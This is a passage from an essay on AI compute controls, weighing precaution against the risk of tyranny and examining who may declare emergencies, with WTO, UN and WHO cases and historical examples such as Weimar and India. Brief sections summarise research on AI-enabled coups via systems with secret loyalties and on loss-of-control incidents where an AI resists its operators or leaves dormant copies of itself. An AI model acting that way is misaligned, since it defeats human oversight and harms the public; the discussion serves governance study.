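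Chips are harder to monitor than uranium because they are useful for almost anything. Apart from bombs, uranium's main use is generating electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors without watching the people who use the power. The same chips can design a drug, run a bank's fraud checks or train a dangerous model, and an inspector may have to look at what people are computing to tell which. Critics of strict compute controls doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy. A rule about where large shipments go avoids most of this problem. A regime that tried to stop every dangerous use would need far more power over ordinary users, and could itself become a catastrophe.

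### When the precaution is the danger

The economist Bryan Caplan has long worried about permanent tyranny. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession, because dictators die and the next leader may not believe in the system. Outside rivals increase this risk, because the regime has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas to keep up, and those ideas may demoralise them. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger was movement towards world government.

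A monopoly on advanced compute would fall short of world government, but it could still remove the outside pressure that Caplan relies on if no other country could keep up without the controlling state's permission. Advanced AI might also make succession easier, since a ruler could hand power to a system that would always uphold the regime's ideology.

Recent work on AI-assisted seizures of power makes this worry more specific. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how senior officials or company executives might do without them by gaining sole access to AI with superhuman skill at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and using it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. The newsletter summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled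 coups*, adds two other routes: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, and systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their frontier systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Chip controls that left frontier AI in the hands of two or three companies in one country would make both harder. But chip controls can also prevent some seizures of power, for example by denying frontier AI to a general who would use it to take over his country. Their effect on the risk of such seizures therefore depends on who keeps access, and a state that kept it for itself would need unusually strong protections against its own leaders.

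Controls on compute could also provoke the conflict they were supposed to prevent. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to go to war before that happens, possibly over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chip factories are. Even without a war, it might rush its own models into use and test them less.

Bostrom's history of the atomic bomb gives another reason to doubt that a government warned of a danger will use its power for safety. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger of nuclear fission, and the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the fear that Nazi Germany would build it first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war, many of them wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence. A supplier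 state that blocked other countries' access to compute for the sake of safety would face the same temptation to use its lead.

### Unequal and irreversible harms

The best answer to this is that the two dangers may differ in size and in how far people could recover from them. Extinction is permanent, whereas tyrannies have ended, sometimes quickly, and even a long one leaves people alive who might end it. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a similar argument about climate change by comparing two bad outcomes. In what she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", governments pay for precautions that turn out not to be needed. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the planet becomes barely habitable. She thinks governments must avoid the second even if nobody can say how likely it is.

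The comparison is fair for a modest chip control, such as a duty to report large clusters, because the worst likely result is wasted effort. It becomes less fair as the control gets stronger. The worst outcome of a near-monopoly on compute is tyranny, which might be as permanent as extinction if AI solved the problem of succession. Some people would consider it worse than extinction, since it could involve vast suffering that nobody could stop.

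Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Once chips have spread, a government can't easily get them back, and Bostrom doubts that states would agree on a response in time after a new danger became obvious, since they managed only limited disarmament during decades under the threat of nuclear war. He considers building a system of control in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who later gained control of the system could use. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a reckless one begun in a panic.

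Winter and Bullock propose a milder way to prepare in *Radical Optionality*. They object that precaution gives governments little idea of what to regulate, since it starts from uncertainty about the dangers, and that strict rules may drive developers to places with less oversight. They want governments to build the ability to regulate AI later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing of models before release and rules that officials can update quickly. These measures would cost taxpayers money but put little burden on companies, and they would be much less useful to a future tyrant than a system that could switch off other countries' chips. But they would do little about a danger that arrives before anyone uses the new powers.

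### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the risk of abuse. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the control, and r the share of that chance that the control removes. C is now the loss from the catastrophe, which the inequality for premise 5 called H. Let q be the chance that the control becomes permanent and abusive, D the loss if it does, and E the certain cost of excluding people from compute in the meantime. In expectation, the control pays only if

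r × p × C > q × D + E.

As an invented example, suppose p is 5 per cent and r is 20 per cent, so the control lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4. This reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.01C. Suppose also that q is 2 per cent and that a permanent, abusive regime would be half as bad as the catastrophe, so D is C/2. The expected loss from abuse is then also 0.01C. The two cancel out, so any harm from exclusion makes the control worse than no control.

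If safeguards such as an expiry clause could halve q to 1 per cent without weakening the control, the expected loss from abuse would fall to 0.005C. The control would then do more good than harm as long as E was below 0.005C. How strict that limit is depends on the size of the catastrophe. If C is the death of all 8 billion people alive, 0.005C is equivalent to 40 million deaths, and few chip controls would do that much harm. If C is a pandemic that kills 20 million people, 0.005C is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and a decade without medical AI in several large countries might well cause more.

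Small changes in the other numbers matter as much. Without E, and with the rest of the original example unchanged, lowering p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the break-even value of q to 0.4 per cent. If p stays at 5 per cent but a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the break-even value is 1 per cent. A government also cannot always raise r without affecting q. Reporting rules might remove little of the danger and carry almost no risk of tyranny, whereas a control strict enough to remove most of the danger would need the inspectors, secrecy and concentrated power that make abuse more likely.

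Nobody can estimate most of these quantities well. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks there is no sound basis for an answer. The value of r depends on how fast algorithms improve and how soon China can make its own advanced chips. Caplan has guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His figure covers every possible cause, but q should include only the risk that the control adds. States' past use of emergency powers gives some evidence about q, but no state has yet had a lasting monopoly on advanced AI. The ratio of D to C is partly a moral judgment, so better data wouldn't settle it.

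Rough ranges are sometimes enough to decide whether a measure is worthwhile. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting wherever in that range the benefits fall. The same method doesn't settle the case for a strong chip control. If r is 20 per cent and p could be between 1 and 20 per cent, the benefit is between 0.002C and 0.04C. If q could be between 0.1 and 10 per cent and D is C/2, the expected loss from abuse is between 0.0005C and 0.05C, which covers the entire range of the benefit.

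Officials in a supplier state are also badly placed to estimate q, because it is partly the chance that they or their successors will abuse the power they are asking for. An American official might put q at 1 per cent and a Brazilian official at 4 per cent. If E is small enough and the other numbers are the same as in the example, the American would conclude that precaution supports the control, and the Brazilian would conclude that precaution rules it out.

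## Who decides that an emergency exists

An American official and a Brazilian official can run the same calculation about the same danger and reach opposite conclusions, so it matters a great deal whose conclusion takes effect. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought this was the basic fact about political power. His 1922 book *Political Theology* opens, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", meaning an emergency that ordinary law can't deal with. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its rule, but his argument still troubles people who despise his politics.

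Carl Schmitt's argument starts from the fact that no legislature can list every danger that might threaten a state. When an unlisted danger arises, somebody has to decide whether it is an emergency. A constitution can specify who decides, but not what he must conclude, and Schmitt inferred that this person stands above the law. In Schmitt's account, the same person also decides how to respond.

Constitutionalists, who think law can limit even emergency power, reply that somebody must use judgment in an emergency, but that different people can declare the emergency, use the powers that follow and review both. In the Roman Republic the Senate called for a dictator, a consul named him, and he had to leave office within six months. In South Africa the president can declare a state of emergency, but it lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and a court may rule the declaration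 invalid.

Schmitt could answer that a president with an army can ignore the court, and some presidents have, but doing so visibly breaks the law and gives soldiers and officials a reason to refuse his orders. If the president were the only legal judge of emergencies, he could declare one without breaking the law, and they would not have that reason.

States have no common sovereign, so nobody has general authority to declare an emergency for all of them. International law has several partial arrangements, which give the decision to very different people.

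### A state that judges its own case

The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, restricts export bans as well as import bans, so a government that blocks chip sales to another member usually needs an exception. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods that supply a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

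The words "which it considers" make this look like a self-judging clause, an exception that lets the state invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. A panel of trade judges first interpreted it in 2019. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI. The United States, which took part as a third party, agreed that the panel could make no findings.

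The panel rejected this view in its report, much of which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. It reasoned that the three situations are there to limit what a member may do, and that they would limit nothing if each member decided for itself whether they existed. The panel also looked at the 1947 negotiations, when the American delegate warned that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun".

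The panel divided the decision between judges and the state, much as a constitutionalist would. Judges can check whether an emergency exists, because that is an objective fact. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes alone aren't enough. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith. It also decides whether its measure is necessary, as long as the measure has some plausible connection to the emergency.

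Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine plainly met that description. The panel said it didn't matter who was responsible for the situation, so Russia could rely on Article XXI even though the emergency followed its own seizure of Crimea. Article 25, the rule on necessity, doesn't let a state rely on a danger it helped cause. A supplier state whose companies build the most feared AI models would therefore prefer Article XXI.

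That state would still have trouble proving an emergency of the right kind. A model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous, but it isn't a crisis between states. The panel also held that the further a situation is from war, the more precisely a member must explain which security interests are at stake. The United States would do better to argue that chips supply China's military, but that is separate from the emergency argument and doesn't cover a Malaysian hospital.

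### Steel, chips and the missing appeal court

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium on national security grounds. China and others complained. American lawyers maintained that Article XXI was self-judging, but according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), they also argued late in the case that there had been an emergency, citing G7 and OECD statements about excess steel production.

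In a December report on China's complaint, a WTO (2022) panel found that a glut of steel was not an "emergency in international relations". 小林 (Kobayashi), in *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese commentary on the case, explains that the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) responded to the ruling the same day, saying that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO ...". The United States then appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, so the ruling has no legal force. Johnson describes such appeals as "appealing into the void" in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. By September 2026 the United States had blocked the selection of new members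 100 times, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports.

China's complaint about chips, DS615, has gone less far. On 12 December 2022 China asked for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, over American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Kanth's *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (2022) reports China's claim that Washington was stretching the idea of national security. Taiwan asked to join the talks, and the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), accepted but repeated that WTO judges can't review national security issues. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending and records no step after February 2023. China has continued to object outside the WTO. In June 2026 its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export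 controls in the name of national security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to settle the legal question in its favour by adopting an official interpretation of Article XXI. Each member would decide for itself both whether its measure was necessary and whether an emergency existed, and judges would only note that the member had invoked the clause. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the proposal in full. The proposal's best argument is that litigation only damages the WTO, since no government will give up a measure it thinks essential to its security when trade judges disapprove.

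Even if the losing government ignores a finding, other countries can use it to judge whether that government's claim was plausible, and so whether to help, comply or retaliate. But the American argument does suggest a compromise, which the Biden administration recommended in 2024. Under a "non-violation" claim, a country can seek redress for lost trade without showing that anyone broke a rule. The government that invoked the emergency could then compensate that country without a ruling on how serious the emergency was. It is unclear from the 2026 proposal whether the Trump administration still supports the idea.

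Adopting the interpretation would require the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's members. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council ended a meeting in October 2026 without deciding on any reforms. Naidu (2026) writes in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* that a fully self-judging clause would protect industrial policy in a way that most developing countries could not use. The same wording can give states very unequal powers. For example, Brazil could declare an emergency as easily as the United States, but it makes no advanced chips to withhold.

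### The Security Council and its vetoes

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member must carry out its binding decisions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it.

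The UN Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could apply the phrase to AI. In 2014 it unanimously called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state had attacked another. If the Council restricted compute, it would also have a better claim to act on behalf of Brazilians and Malaysians than the US government does when it regulates compute.

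The vetoes make such a decision unlikely. In December 2021 twelve members supported a resolution on the security risks of climate change, but Russia vetoed it. In February 2022 Russia was able to veto a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine because the rule that makes a party to a dispute abstain doesn't cover enforcement decisions. The United States could likewise block a finding that an American company's model threatened the world, and China could do the same for a Chinese company's model. The Council would therefore rarely declare an emergency, real or false, about the companies most likely to cause a real one.

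### The health emergency model

The World Health Organization (WHO) separates declaring an emergency from the power to act on it. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The Director-General then convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, and decides whether to declare an emergency after considering the committee's advice and hearing from the affected government.

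The World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an emergency can be fast. Its emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020, but met again a week later and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General made the same day. The procedure also makes the Director-General responsible for the decision when the experts disagree. In July 2022, nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the Director-General declared one and gave his reasons.

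A declaration gives the Director-General hardly any new power. He can issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them, but he can't close a border or seize a vaccine. He therefore has little to gain from a false alarm, which makes his judgment easier to trust, but governments can also ignore the declaration more easily. Many did little in the weeks after the January 2020 declaration. Chatham House blames the poor international response partly on the WHO's lack of enforcement powers, and partly on disputes about where the virus came from and which experts to believe.

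People outside the WHO can still gain from a declaration. In June 2009 it declared an influenza pandemic, which triggered orders under vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The virus proved milder than many had feared. The WHO had kept the committee's membership secret. When it published the names the following year, it disclosed that several members had links to drug companies. An independent review found no evidence that money had influenced the decision but criticised the secrecy. A similar committee for AI would have to publish its members' interests from the start, because so many experts work or have worked for AI companies, or own shares in them.

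### How often an alarm would be right

A different judge can still be wrong about whether an emergency exists. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, point out that the evidence for an emergency may be secret, and that the same trade restriction may protect a country's security or only its industry. Outsiders who can't see the evidence will sometimes accept false claims of emergency and reject true ones.

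Even a fairly accurate decider can raise mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one suspected emergency in 50 is real, and that the decider recognises 90 per cent of the real ones but wrongly declares an emergency in 10 per cent of the other cases. The chance that a declaration is right is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16.

In an example with 10,000 suspected emergencies, 200 are real, and the decider catches 180 of them. The decider also declares an emergency in 980 of the 9,800 harmless cases. Only 180 of its 1,160 declarations are therefore right.

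Suppose a second body, just as accurate, examines each declaration and must agree before anyone acts. It confirms 162 of the 180 real emergencies and only 98 of the 980 false alarms, so 62 per cent of the confirmed declarations are correct.

This works only if the second body's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both bodies read the same flawed report from the same company, they will tend to make the same mistake. The last row of the table shows the result if the second body copies the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest.

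| | Emergencies declared | Declared and real | Share that are right | Real ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 1,160 | 180 | 16% | 20 |
| Two independent deciders | 260 | 162 | 62% | 38 |
| Second decider copies half the time | 710 | 171 | 24% | 29 |

The second check misses 18 more real emergencies and delays the response to all the others. Let B be the harm that a prompt response to a real emergency prevents, and F the harm that a response to a false one does. If the check took no time, it would be worth having whenever F was more than about a fiftieth of B. If the delay reduced the benefit of responding by a third, F would have to be more than about a twelfth of B.

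As with premise 5, a false alarm can also lead to a catastrophe, such as a war. This weakens the argument from defenders of unilateral action that when B is human extinction, no false alarm could do even a fiftieth as much harm. Instead of waiting for the check, the first decider could immediately impose a freeze that would end after two weeks unless the second body confirmed it. Real emergencies would get an immediate response, and 882 of the 980 false alarms would lead to two weeks of lost trade instead of years. The freeze would still end too early in the 18 real emergencies that the second body failed to recognise.

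All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what share of suspected AI emergencies would turn out to be real, which nobody knows. If one in five were real, a single decider with the same accuracy would be right 69 per cent of the time when declaring an emergency. Filtering out most of the weak cases before anyone had to decide could therefore help as much as a second opinion.

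### Who holds the evidence about AI

Most evidence about a dangerous AI model is on its developer's computers, whereas doctors from many countries can examine the patients in a disease outbreak. Chatham House says that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments can't coordinate a response to threats they can't see.

Those companies have a stake in the decision. A developer has reason to play up dangers in a rival's model and play down dangers in its own, which an emergency could stop it from selling. American developers may gain if an emergency keeps chips from Chinese competitors, but Nvidia would lose sales. Governments have similar interests. The United States could preserve its lead by declaring an emergency over foreign compute, and China could get more chips by denying that one exists.

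A decider with a stake in the outcome can do as much damage as an incompetent one. If the decider in the example still caught 90 per cent of real emergencies but wrongly declared one in 30 per cent of the other cases, only about 6 per cent of its declarations would be right. An independent check would raise that share to about 36 per cent, so most declarations would still be wrong.

Government safety institutes are the obvious candidates for that check. Chatham House wants them to act as technical authorities in a crisis, since they have testing agreements with developers and already work with one another. UK AISI has shown that it will publish awkward findings, including the attacks that AI agents carried out during its own exercise, and Britain isn't one of the main supplier states. But UK AISI depends on American companies for access to their models and on the British government, a close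 American ally, so Malaysians might reasonably want somebody else on the panel as well.

In the 2008 financial crisis, no designated body was responsible for deciding that an emergency existed. Central banks and finance ministries acted quickly, and the G20 became the main forum for coordinating them. Chatham House considers the speed a success, but notes that the new rules came mostly from institutions dominated by rich countries. Poorer countries had little say over the remedies, though the crisis hurt them too.

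### Triggers that governments agree in advance

Chatham House proposes that governments partly decide in advance what counts as an emergency. Each would pass a law giving itself contingency powers that took effect automatically under specific, predefined conditions. The powers would include demanding data quickly and temporarily restricting AI operations, and courts would limit their use. Governments could also agree on international "red lines" for unacceptable AI risk, which would activate shared procedures when a system crossed one.

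Bank regulation already works in a similar way. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began scoring the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. These rules apply without anyone declaring an emergency, so a minister cannot exempt a favoured bank by denying that one exists.

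Agreeing on a trigger early also makes bias less of a problem. Governments that chose one today wouldn't know whether an American, Chinese or French model would meet it first, so each would have some reason to choose a fair one. If they waited until after the event, they would already know whom a declaration would hurt.

Schmitt's objection still applies in a weaker form, because somebody must decide whether a system has met the condition. A trigger such as "the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" describes the danger well, but people can easily disagree about whether a model has met it. A compute threshold is easy to check but may miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one. A developer can also avoid triggering a capability threshold by testing its model badly. The people who run the tests therefore have much of the power that Schmitt gave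 to the sovereign, though within narrower limits.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes some of China's plans for AI emergencies. The country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee divide incidents into four levels of severity and set out four phases of work: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and recovering. But existing Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risk. Developers would have to say in advance which dangerous capabilities they would test for and which safeguards each result would trigger.

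A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Its red lines cover biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice and California's law cover similar dangers. If regulators in all three places already worry about the same capabilities, an international trigger for declaring an emergency is easier to imagine than the quarrels over chips suggest.

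These rules also require developers to report incidents within days. California gives them 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report. But the reports go to the authorities in each place, so a Brazilian regulator might learn nothing from them.

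### Circuit breakers and escalation

Plans for a loss of control have to work even faster. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too quickly for people to follow, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. When a system is working against its operators, officials would authorise increasingly harsh steps, beginning with closer monitoring. Later steps could include cutting off compute and, at the extreme, shutting down power grids, which would cause catastrophic harm to the people who depend on them.

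The harder an emergency measure is to undo, the stronger the case for having someone other than whoever invokes it confirm the emergency. A stock exchange that halts trading by mistake can reopen within minutes, so a crude automatic rule is good enough. A false alarm that shut down a country's electricity could kill many people, and one that denied a country chips for years could damage its hospitals and industry.

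Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself and return when officials relaxed their measures, so he would keep containment in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. An automatic two-week limit could then be dangerous, but without one officials might keep the controls forever, because they can rarely prove that no copy exists anywhere. The second body would also have to judge whether the threat was gone, and do so again at each renewal.

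Gruetzemacher's plan covers what to do once somebody has established that control is lost. It leaves out detection and verification, so a supplier state that adopted it would still need a way to convince the countries whose data centres it wanted to switch off. It also leaves out the geopolitical consequences, though he acknowledges that a system spread across borders would require either coordination between states or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

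### Speed against impartiality

Speed is the best argument for letting the supplier state decide. That state can see much of the evidence, stop a shipment within hours, and act without a rival's veto. It would be absurd to wait for the Security Council before cutting off a data centre whose model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus.

That case supports a narrow power. The state could act at once against a particular model or cluster if a condition that other governments had accepted beforehand was met, while an outside body started checking the evidence. A committee modeled on the WHO's could do this within days if developers had to show it their tests and its members included people from countries without advanced AI companies. If the evidence were secret, a few members with security clearance could examine it and publish their conclusion without the details. After the emergency,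 another body could assess whether the state had told the truth, as in Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's scheme for holding states accountable when they use preventive force.

Nothing like this exists yet for compute. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry a warning, and the proposed Manchester Compact could provide independent experts, but neither has the job of deciding whether an emergency exists. In the meantime, a supplier state that wanted others to believe its claim of an emergency could invite outsiders to check it.

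The need for speed is a much weaker reason to refuse outside review of a licensing system than of an emergency measure. The WTO panel on Russia's transit restrictions took about two and a half years from Ukraine's first request for talks, which is far too long for an emergency. But the American restrictions on advanced chips for China are now more than four years old, and even a review that slow could have finished before the end of 2025.

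## What states have done with emergency powers

Governments have declared emergencies over invasions, floods, strikes and bank runs, leaving a long record of what they do with the extra power and whether they give it back. This record bears on two quantities in the break-even calculation for chip controls: the chance that a control becomes permanent and abusive, and the harm from excluding people from compute for as long as the control lasts.

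### Emergencies and democratic decline

Nine out of ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024). *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, a chapter of the same book, counts at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Governments declare more states of emergency where the constitution makes it easy.

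*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tested whether states of emergency harm democracy, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means losing some democratic attributes, which is well short of becoming a dictatorship. The increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies normally eroded in a year, 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

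The figure is rough. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same period and number of countries and put the increase at 59 per cent. A larger problem is that governments tend to declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble, so a declaration can be a symptom of that trouble, though it can also make the trouble worse.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 years of government across many countries are years of severe unrest. Suppose also that democracy erodes in 10 per cent of the troubled years and 2.5 per cent of the calm ones, and that emergencies make no difference. If governments declare an emergency in half of the troubled years and 5 per cent of the calm ones, democracy will erode in 11 of the 140 emergency years (8 per cent) and in 29 of the other 860 (3 per cent). The rate of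 erosion would be more than twice as high in emergency years, even though emergencies had caused none of it. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for other possible causes of decline, but researchers can adjust only for what somebody has measured. A leader's private plan to stay in office is hard to measure, and it could lead to both the emergency and the erosion.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner comparison because governments do not cause them in order to gain power. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt compared death tolls from disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must agree, and which events qualify. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.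 They then estimated the number of deaths, adjusting for how many people each disaster affected and for the country's income, population and form of government.

More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. The pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which suggests that the powers themselves may not have caused the deaths. Perhaps countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions also tend to have governments that handle disasters badly. The safest reading is that the study found no sign of stronger powers saving lives.

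*Worth the Sacrifice?* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) found no relationship between governments' violations of democratic standards and their countries' Covid-19 death rates, though it was published in the pandemic's first year. About half the world's states declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020. The others did not, partly because ordinary law already gave them broad powers.

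All these studies cover governments ruling their own people. Nobody has a comparable dataset on emergency powers over foreigners, so evidence about those powers has to come from individual cases.

### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures he needed if public order was in serious danger. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel any of his measures. The constitution left the details to a later law, but the Reichstag never passed one.

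The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 well over a hundred times, first against armed uprisings and then, during the hyperinflation of 1923, to make economic policy. The republic survived those years, so the article seemed to work.

The check on Article 48 failed in July 1930. The chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, couldn't get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg issued it by decree. The Reichstag cancelled the decree. Hindenburg then used a different power to dissolve the Reichstag and issued the budget again. At the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats stopped opposing Brüning's decrees because they feared another election would help the Nazis even more. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while the president issued about 60 emergency decrees. In July of that year Brüning's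 successor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Schmitt was one of the lawyers who defended the takeover in court.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On the night of 27 February somebody set fire to the Reichstag building, and the next day President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending seven constitutional rights "until further notice". Police arrested thousands of Communists in the weeks around the election of 5 March. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without it.

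The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis had chosen every member of the Reichstag, which renewed the act. The fire decree lasted until 1945.

Article 48 was one of several causes of the Weimar Republic's fall. Mass unemployment and large parties that opposed democracy would have strained any constitution. But years of government by decree had made further decrees seem normal, and Hitler was able to suspend civil liberties across the country in a day without a new law.

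### India, 1975 to 1977

When Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India in June 1975, an earlier one was still in force. It dated from the 1971 war with Pakistan, which had lasted about two weeks.

On 12 June a court in Allahabad found that Gandhi had broken election law and barred her from elected office for six years. Her opponents demanded that she resign. On the night of 25 June, the president proclaimed at her request that "internal disturbance" threatened India's security, and most of the cabinet found out the next morning.

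Gandhi's government then used the law to disable the institutions that could have stopped it. Officials cut off the electricity to Delhi's newspapers and later censored them. Police detained more than 100,000 people without trial, including leading opposition politicians. Parliament amended the constitution so that no court could review the proclamation, rewrote election law so that the case against her collapsed, and twice postponed the general election. In April 1976 the Supreme Court held by four votes to one that detainees had no right to ask a court to release them.

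The government also pursued aims unrelated to disturbance. It cleared slums and gave local officials targets for sterilising people. Doctors carried out about 8 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, many of them on people whom officials had threatened with losing wages or housing.

Gandhi called an election in January 1977, perhaps because she expected to win. She lost badly, and her government ended the emergency before leaving office. The next parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency.

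India's national government has other emergency powers over individual states. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018–19 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The national government was ruling the region directly at the time, so there was no state legislature that could refuse the change.

### Powers that governments gave back

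The early Roman dictatorship has a better reputation. According to Roman historians, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks, though he could have stayed for six months. Those historians wrote centuries later and liked stories with a moral, but most dictators seem to have left on time for roughly three hundred years. A dictator usually had one job, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election, and the ordinary magistrates stayed in office while he did it. The office became dangerous when ambitious men removed its limits. After marching on Rome, Sulla became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

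Many pandemic powers ended too. New Zealand's national emergency began in March 2020 and expired after seven days unless the government extended it. The government extended it six times and let it end in May. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed on schedule after two years, although ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that is still in force. In the United States, Congress voted to end the national emergency over Covid-19, and President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023.

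In all three countries, people could see the danger receding because newspapers printed the number of cases every day. Voters also wanted their old lives back. Both pressures would be weaker against a chip control, because nobody publishes a daily measure of how close AI is to escaping human control, and foreign buyers can't vote in the country that restricts their purchases.

Hungary shows that a government can end one emergency but keep emergency powers by declaring another. In May 2022, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine, ended its Covid emergency a week later, and kept renewing the Ukraine emergency for years.

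### America's standing emergencies

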